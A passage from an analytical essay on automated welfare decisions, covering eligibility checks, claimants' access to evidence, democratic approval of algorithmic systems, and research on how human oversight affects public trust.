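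Money is central to the dispute. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were below the income limit, but its R33.6 billion budget for 2024–25 was enough for only about 8 million. Paying all 18.3 million people R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year. Parliament may decide that the country can afford to help only 8 million people, but it should then say who has to go without. If it leaves that to the eligibility checks, people will lose out because they have an outdated record, no phone or a brother who gives them money.

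### Access to the evidence

Even if the woman with the R700 deposit can submit new evidence, she needs to know which payment to explain. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that an explanation is not enough to contest a decision. If she receives a letter giving too high an income as the reason, she has an explanation, but to challenge the decision she needs to see the record behind it and test whether a different record would change the result.

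Stewart's main proposal, "counterfactual interrogation", would let a claimant, or someone acting for her, rerun the decision with altered information without seeing the inside of the model. If deleting the R700 deposit turned a rejection into an approval, she would know what to dispute. A fraudster could also use it to learn how much income he could hide. That is a reason to let only licensed representatives use it in sensitive cases, as Stewart suggests for high-risk fields.

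He supports the proposal with 168 legal cases from 19 countries about algorithms used in fields including employment, credit and government benefits. In the completed cases, people with at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while those with no access succeeded in one of 11.

Some of this gap comes from how Stewart found and classified the cases. He searched legal databases, regulators' published actions, academic surveys, journalism and the case lists of advocacy groups. From the regulators he included consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000, most of which also met his definition of success. Successful cases were therefore more likely to enter the sample. He could also classify people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about a system, which people with strong cases are more likely to do. He classified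 all the cases himself, although he reclassified 50 of them two weeks later with largely consistent results.

The group without access is also very small, and 17 of its 28 cases were still unresolved. If all 17 eventually succeeded, that group's success rate would rise from 9% to 64%. Stewart accepts that selection almost certainly affects the figures and does not claim that access causes success. The figures do not show that 93% of refused claimants would win if they saw their files. The stronger argument for access is that a claimant cannot correct a record she is not allowed to see.

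### When the majority approves

Public approval, the second stage of Green's proposal, would give a system more democratic authority than a minister's signature or a vendor's contract does. But it does not guarantee that the system is just. Suppose a town has 100,000 voters, 2,000 of whom claim a benefit. New software would save each of the other voters €20 a year, partly by wrongly stopping 300 claimants' payments for a month. If everyone votes in their own interest, the claimants lose by 98,000 votes to 2,000.

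Most voters are probably less selfish than this, and hearing from claimants may change some minds. But a majority can sincerely believe that harsh checks are fair because its members have never had to live with them. The Dutch parliament, for instance, approved the harsh childcare benefit law. Large numbers are not always enough to protect the poor either. Millions of South Africans qualified for the distress grant, but ministers set its rules by regulation, so they never had a direct vote on the bank check.

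Approval also means less if people do not know what they are approving. If Amsterdam had held a vote just before the pilot, residents could have read that Smart Check was fairer and more effective than staff, and might sensibly have voted for it. The pilot then undermined both claims. It would be better to approve a limited trial first, publish the results and require a second decision before full use. A council of claimants could help choose the tests, because its members know how an investigation affects them. They would need independent technical advice, enough time and probably payment, or the agency would hear mainly from those who can afford to attend.

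All of this takes time, and delay can also hurt claimants. South Africa needed to pay people quickly in 2020, and a year of consultation would have left many of them hungry. Checks also cause delays. When the bank check became compulsory in 2022, payments under the new rules did not begin until mid-June because SASSA first had to buy the banking services needed for the check. The campaigners called the delay "a deliberate act of cruelty".

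A sensible compromise is to set stricter requirements for software that refuses, stops or reclaims money than for software that only pays people. Parents should not have to wait for a public inquiry before they can receive child benefit automatically. An agency that wants to suspend payments by algorithm can usually wait for one, because it can keep using its existing checks. If it later has to switch the system off, it should continue paying existing claimants until officials have reviewed their cases.

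Even when an informed public approves an excellent system, it cannot settle each case. A system that decides 100,000 claims with a 1% error rate gets 1,000 wrong. Voters may have accepted that rate, but none of them decided that a particular claimant should lose money she is legally owed. She needs an appeal where she can present evidence to someone who can restore the payment. In case the rule itself is at fault, she also needs rights that the majority cannot easily vote away, such as the right to social assistance in South Africa's constitution.

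Enforcing those rights gives power to judges, whom voters usually cannot remove. This objection has some force, but how much depends on what the judges order. An order to accept a bank statement on appeal leaves nearly all of the policy to parliament, even if more eligible people get paid as a result. An order to raise the grant involves judges much more deeply in taxing and spending, so the Treasury's concern about who sets the budget is harder to dismiss.

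## Social trust and trust in government

Many supporters of human oversight expect it to preserve public trust as well as claimants' rights. Courts can protect those rights by ordering an agency to hear a claimant's evidence, but they can't make people trust the agency. Whether oversight preserves trust depends partly on which kind of trust its supporters mean.

### Three kinds of trust

Social trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Institutional trust is confidence in government or a particular agency. *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Parviainen, Koski and colleagues, 2025) describes social trust as horizontal, because it exists between citizens, and institutional trust as vertical. Trust in a tool is narrower than either, and means expecting a particular program to work properly.

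A person can have any combination of trust in an automated system, trust in government and trust in strangers. Suppose a woman trusts an online housing benefit calculator because it has always been right, but distrusts the ministry because it cut the benefit last year. She would also leave her suitcase with a stranger on a train. If the ministry improves the calculator, she may trust the calculator more, but she has no new reason to trust ministers or strangers more. A trial in which claimants trust a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that they trust the government that bought it.

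Rothstein and Uslaner note in *All for All* that people with high social trust also tend to think better of their country's democratic institutions. Perhaps good institutions make people trust one another, or people who trust others are readier to trust officials, or a secure income encourages both kinds of trust. Parviainen and colleagues conclude that researchers still do not know how strong the link is or which way the causation runs. They also cite OECD findings that trust in government is lower among people who are financially insecure or belong to a group that faces discrimination. Many benefit claimants are in one of these positions, so an agency may have to win the trust of people who are less trusting of government than average.

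### How a welfare office could affect trust in strangers

Scandinavian countries have large welfare states, many voluntary associations and high social capital, the trust and networks that help people cooperate. This combination once puzzled researchers who studied social capital, because some theorists expected a large welfare state to weaken voluntary associations and, with them, social capital. In *Social Capital in the Social Democratic Welfare State* (2001), the political scientist Bo Rothstein found no decline in Sweden comparable to the sharp fall in social capital in the United States since the 1950s. He linked this to how Sweden had set up its social programmes.

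Kumlin and Rothstein (2005), in *Making and Breaking Social Capital*, examined how the design of welfare institutions could affect social trust. Rothstein proposes that because people cannot check the honesty of millions of strangers, they may generalise from the public officials they deal with. If an official whose job requires impartiality appears to cheat or play favourites, a claimant might conclude that people with no such duty are even less reliable. A claimant who also believes that other claimants get their money by lying has a second reason to distrust strangers.

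A universal benefit gives people little reason to suspect officials of unfairness or claimants of cheating. Dutch parents, for example, receive child benefit at a published rate that is the same for every eligible child of a given age. A means-tested programme pays only people whose income is low enough, so somebody has to examine their circumstances. Claimants may then suspect the official of being unfair, especially if he has discretion and they cannot see how he treated others. The official and taxpayers may suspect claimants of hiding income to get the benefit. Kumlin and Rothstein tested the idea with Swedish survey data and found that contact with universal institutions was associated with higher social trust, and experience of needs-tested programmes with lower social trust.

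Officials can damage trust by using their discretion unfairly or appearing to, and consistent rules can protect against this. The mechanism therefore gives no reason to prefer human officials to software. The young Dutch women who received smaller student grants than men, for example, had good reason to distrust officials, and a fixed formula would have spared them the unfair treatment.

Software can also spread suspicion more widely than officials could. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, threshold A flagged 6,100, although only 2,000 of the 100,000 were wrong. A newspaper reader who assumes that everyone investigated is cheating will think there are about three times as many cheats as wrong claims, some of which will be innocent mistakes. Parviainen and colleagues suggest that policymakers may adopt such systems partly because they distrust citizens, but add that very little is known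 about this. If they are right, a government could buy fraud software because it suspects claimants, and the number of investigations could then seem to justify the purchase.

### Cause and effect in the Swedish data

Rothstein's mechanism would explain why people with experience of needs-tested programmes trust others less, but the same pattern could appear even if claiming a benefit had no effect on trust.

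Suppose 500 people have secure jobs and 500 have insecure ones. Of those with secure jobs, 70% think most people can be trusted, compared with 50% of those with insecure jobs. In a given year, 50 people from the secure group and 250 from the insecure group claim a benefit, and nobody's trust changes as a result. A survey would still find that 53% of claimants trust most people, compared with 63% of everyone else, because most claimants came from the less trusting group.

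Comparing people with similar jobs and incomes helps, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. Job loss is especially difficult to account for, because it may reduce a person's trust in others at the same time as it leads them to claim benefits.

The causation could also run from trust to welfare policy. Voters who trust each other may be more willing to pay for universal benefits because they do not expect strangers to abuse those benefits. Rothstein (2008) raises the question in the title *Is the Universal Welfare State a Cause or an Effect of Social Capital?*, and the answer may well be both. *Social Trust* (2021) describes a vicious circle in which low trust weakens solidarity and compliance. Welfare services for groups with low trust then risk becoming slower and less efficient, which lowers those groups' trust further.

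Kumlin and Rothstein's work compares types of welfare programme rather than officials with computers. Even if universal benefits do create social trust, an agency cannot infer from this how automating a means-tested benefit would affect trust. A fully automated means test still divides people into those who qualify and those who do not, and taxpayers may still wonder who is cheating. But automation could make the test less humiliating if earnings data arrive directly from the tax authority and nobody has to question the claimant about her wages. An agency could measure the effect on trust by automating the test in some randomly chosen districts a year before the others, and surveying people in all of them about social trust at the start and end of that year.

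### What British respondents thought of AI in government

Wuttke and colleagues used a survey experiment to study institutional trust and test their theory about the three problems of delegation. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK from an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short vignettes about how a government might work, one each on tax, welfare and bail, and was randomly assigned one of five versions of each.

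In the human version of the welfare vignette, officials check documents by hand, take four to six weeks to process a standard application and sometimes make mistakes. In the second version, an AI system processes every application, often approves simple ones within 24 hours and applies the criteria consistently. The other three versions describe the same benefits but each add a problem. In one, the agency has lost the staff who could run the welfare system without AI (dependency). In another, people can hardly challenge the AI's decisions (contestability), and in the last, nobody knows how the AI reaches them (assessability).

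After each vignette, participants rated statements from 1 to 7. Two statements measured trust in government and two measured the feeling of having lost control. The table shows the average ratings, some of which are the average for the human version plus the estimated effect.

| Version of the vignette | Trust in government, all three fields | Trust in government, welfare only | Felt loss of control, all three fields | Felt loss of control, welfare only |
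|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 2.97 | 4.14 | 4.24 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 3.64 | 4.50 | 4.47 |
| AI with benefits, plus dependency | 2.70 | 2.73 | 5.43 | 5.44 |
| AI with benefits, plus poor contestability | 2.76 | 2.77 | 5.36 | 5.38 |
| AI with benefits, plus poor assessability | 2.66 | 2.57 | 5.43 | 5.58 |

Reading about AI's benefits raised trust by half a point on average, and by two-thirds of a point for welfare. It also increased people's sense of having lost control, though for welfare alone this increase fell just short of statistical significance. Wuttke and colleagues see this as a trade-off, since people can appreciate a better service and still feel they have less say over it.

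The gain in trust is hard to interpret because the human vignette focuses on delay and error, and the AI vignette on speed and consistency. One of the two trust statements is about whether the government can make "quick and good decisions", so a description of a quick system was almost certain to score well. The result shows that people prefer a fast, careful service to a slow, careless one, but not that they would prefer software to officials who were just as fast.

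The contestability version is the most relevant to human oversight. In its welfare vignette, an official must formally approve every decision, but the remaining staff have so many cases that they approve most without meaningful review. Felt loss of control was 5.38, compared with 4.24 for human administration. The average across all three fields was almost the same, at 5.36, but it includes a bail vignette about difficult appeals in which no one nominally approves the decisions.

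The fall in trust in government was much less clear for welfare, at 0.20 points below the level under human administration, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.114). Wuttke and colleagues say their findings hold in all three fields, which is true for loss of control but too strong for trust, because in welfare only poor assessability reduced trust significantly below the human level. Trust was still 0.87 points lower than in the version that only praised AI. Learning about the hollow approval and the other problems cancelled the whole gain in trust from a faster service.

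The vignette with the nominal reviewer also mentions staff cuts, a first appeal decided by AI and a second that few disadvantaged people could manage, so it is impossible to say how much of the effect came from the reviewer. None of the welfare vignettes describes an official who reviews the AI's decisions properly, so the experiment cannot show how much good oversight would help. Participants were also told outright that the approval was empty, whereas a real claimant usually sees only a letter with an official's name on it.

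After the human vignettes, 45.4% of respondents wanted more AI in government. Among those who had read about the benefits of AI, the share was 23%, perhaps because they felt that the government in the vignette already used enough. After the three versions with problems, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less. The working paper also gives 45.4% as the share who felt a lack of control after the human vignettes. This may be a copying error, since its supplementary tables imply that about 44% wanted more AI, so the figure probably belongs to that question. The averages in the table do not depend on this figure.

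Wuttke and colleagues see these results as signs of "failure by success", in which people welcome AI at first and turn against it as they learn about its problems. The experiment makes this plausible, but it compared different vignettes at a single point in time. In real life, people may never hear about the problems, or may get used to them. The sample resembled the UK population in age, sex and political affiliation, but it was not random, and the study did not single out benefit claimants.

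*Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, which draws on a survey in Germany, also found that people were generally sceptical of AI in politics. People more committed to liberal democracy were less supportive of AI, but only in high-level politics. This fits the distinction between making a policy and applying it, since someone who opposes letting an algorithm set the budget may still accept one that calculates her child benefit.

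### Does adding a human make decisions seem fairer?

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of human involvement in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025). They showed 223 people from an online panel a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. For some participants, an AI system evaluated a reported home and its result alone led to a warning letter. For the others, a civil servant considered the AI's result and decided whether to send the letter.

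Participants thought far better of the process when it included the civil servant. Her presence accounted for about 32% of the variation in how able they thought the decision-maker was, and 18% of the variation in how benevolent. In a further analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, it accounted for 24% of the variation in perceived integrity. These are large effects for changing one detail in a story. Participants also rated the process as fairer, by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale, apparently because they thought the decision-maker was more able and more honest.

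But they did not think it was kind. On a scale from −3 to 3, average benevolence was −1.68 for the AI alone and −0.49 with the civil servant. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may judge public authorities more harshly because they cannot choose a different one. Some participants may also have thought a warning letter was too severe, whoever sent it. Those who agreed more with the rules on holiday rentals had a slight tendency to credit the decision-maker with more integrity. Likewise, a voter who favours a crackdown on welfare fraud may find a harsh check fair because she supports its purpose.

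The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one of them their own, that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between an algorithm alone and an algorithm with a human. In those experiments the human supervised the algorithm, either in every case or only in uncertain ones, whereas in the new experiment the human made the decision after receiving a recommendation. The researchers think this may explain the difference in results. If so, people care about what the human does and not just whether one is present, which would be good news for agencies with serious oversight. The results may also differ because participants in the new experiment answered questions about the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before questions about fairness, which may have encouraged them to think about the civil servant.

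*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 43 people used a self-service kiosk for public services while a researcher secretly played the part of the machine. The researchers varied how much was at stake and how humans and AI shared the decision. According to OwnYourAI's summary, the ratings showed no significant effects, but in interviews people said they valued meaningful human involvement, dialogue and a way to appeal. With only 43 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It is also possible that people value human involvement in principle but think little about it while using a kiosk that works.

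These participants judged scenarios or simulated services, and none of them risked losing money they needed for rent. The interviews that Yurrita and colleagues held before their experiment included 21 people with a personal stake, but these were owners who let out their homes to tourists, and their circumstances are very different from those of benefit claimants.

Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten applicants for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, all of whom had been rejected at least once. Each applicant tried a language-model assistant that explained the rules. Some caseworkers had been supportive and had made it easier for applicants to be honest about their finances, while others had been hostile or suspicious and had made applicants feel like criminals. Several applicants expected it to be easier to ask an AI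 questions, and one thought people would feel "watched less".

These applicants sometimes found dealing with a human to be the problem, much like the suspicion Rothstein describes in means-tested programmes, so we shouldn't assume that every claimant finds an official reassuring. But ten people recruited from an online forum, nine of them with at least a bachelor's degree, cannot represent the 41 million who receive SNAP. The assistant also only answered questions, and an applicant who likes asking a machine about the rules might still want a person to decide whether she gets the money.

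Jo and colleagues warn that some of this trust in AI may be excessive. They found that applicants often preferred caseworkers or AI without clear evidence of how well either performed. Most people who answer surveys on the subject probably also lack this evidence, since few have seen an agency's error rate.

### Measuring trust after a scandal

People who received an unlawful Robodebt notice, or lost their home in the Dutch childcare scandal, had good reason to lose trust in government. It is hard to measure how much trust a scandal destroyed, and national averages are a poor guide. Robodebt failed in court a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Dutch government resigned during it, so the pandemic could have changed people's trust in either government for reasons unrelated to benefits.

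A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can better estimate how unlawful debts affect trust. Suppose average trust fell from 6 to 3 on a ten-point scale among people who received unlawful debts, and from 6 to 5 among similar claimants without debts. If trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the debts reduced the first group's trust by two points. The second group may also have lost some trust from reading about the scandal, so two points might understate the scandal's effect.

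Such a survey would still not show how much automation contributed to the loss of trust. Dutch parents suffered from a discriminatory model, an all-or-nothing rule, hostile officials and courts that sided with the authority for years. A parent who says she no longer trusts the government may not know which of these changed her mind. To isolate the model's effect, a researcher would have to compare these parents with others who faced the same rule and officials without the model.

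The effects could also depend on what a government does next. Parviainen and colleagues cite research that found more than 60 cases in which governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused automated decision-making projects. A cancellation may lower trust because it reveals a failure, or raise it because it shows that somebody noticed and acted. A survey might find that Amsterdam's residents trusted their city less after it abandoned Smart Check, even though the city had acted more responsibly than one that kept using a biased model.

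Lower trust is not always bad. Parviainen and colleagues cite the political scientist Russell Hardin, who argued that distrust is a proper response to a government that performs poorly. A claimant who distrusts an agency because it sent her a false debt under Robodebt is more likely to check its next letter, and may object before it takes more of her money.

### Earned trust and reassurance

Trust is earned when people trust an institution because it is reliable, and would stop if they learned it had become worse. Reassurance also makes people more confident, but it works whether or not the institution deserves that confidence. An official's signature may produce earned trust if the official has studied the file, but it only reassures if the official had 300 files to approve that day. A claimant cannot tell which of these happened.

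Surveys of public trust can mislead about an agency's legitimacy. In the earlier thought experiment, the northern and southern agencies each make 100 mistakes in 10,000 claims, but at the southern agency an official signs every decision without being able to judge it. Suppose 40% of the public trust the northern agency and 60% trust the southern one, because some people wrongly believe the official is catching mistakes. The higher trust is not evidence that the southern agency is more legitimate, because that agency gives claimants no better reasons and no better chance of a correct decision.

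The reassurance could also do harm. Suppose 60 of the mistakes at each agency are wrongful refusals, and everyone who appeals against one wins. In the north, 30 of the 60 people appeal, but in the south only 20 do, because the others assume an official has already checked their claim. Ten more people in the south then go without money they are owed. Yet the southern agency could report higher public trust and fewer appeals, and a minister might take both as signs that its oversight works.

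People may also trust an authority because they feel powerless. Parviainen and colleagues draw on psychological research suggesting that people who face procedures they cannot understand may feel insecure and compensate by trusting those in charge too much. If this happens in welfare, an opaque system could raise measured trust while leaving claimants worse protected, and the people with the most to lose might be the least inclined to complain.

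A fairly simple experiment could separate these two kinds of trust. Researchers would tell one group of participants that software decides alone, a second that an official reviews its decisions and catches 5 of every 100 mistakes, and a third that the official catches 50. If the second and third groups trusted the agency equally, and more than the first did, the mere presence of a human would be reassuring them. If only the third group trusted it more, their trust would depend on how many mistakes the official catches. Neither Wuttke and colleagues nor Yurrita and colleagues varied the reviewer's performance, so their results cannot show which kind of trust human involvement produces.

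An agency that wants to earn trust can publish how well its reviewers perform, including how many planted errors they caught, how many correct decisions they wrongly changed and how long wrongly suspended claimants waited for their money. Jo and colleagues similarly recommend that agencies disclose performance measures for caseworkers and AI systems, so that applicants can use evidence to choose between them. Poor figures would lower trust at first, and an agency that fears this may prefer to say only that a human makes every decision. But a claimant who learns that reviewers catch only five of every hundred mistakes has a good reason to check her own award.
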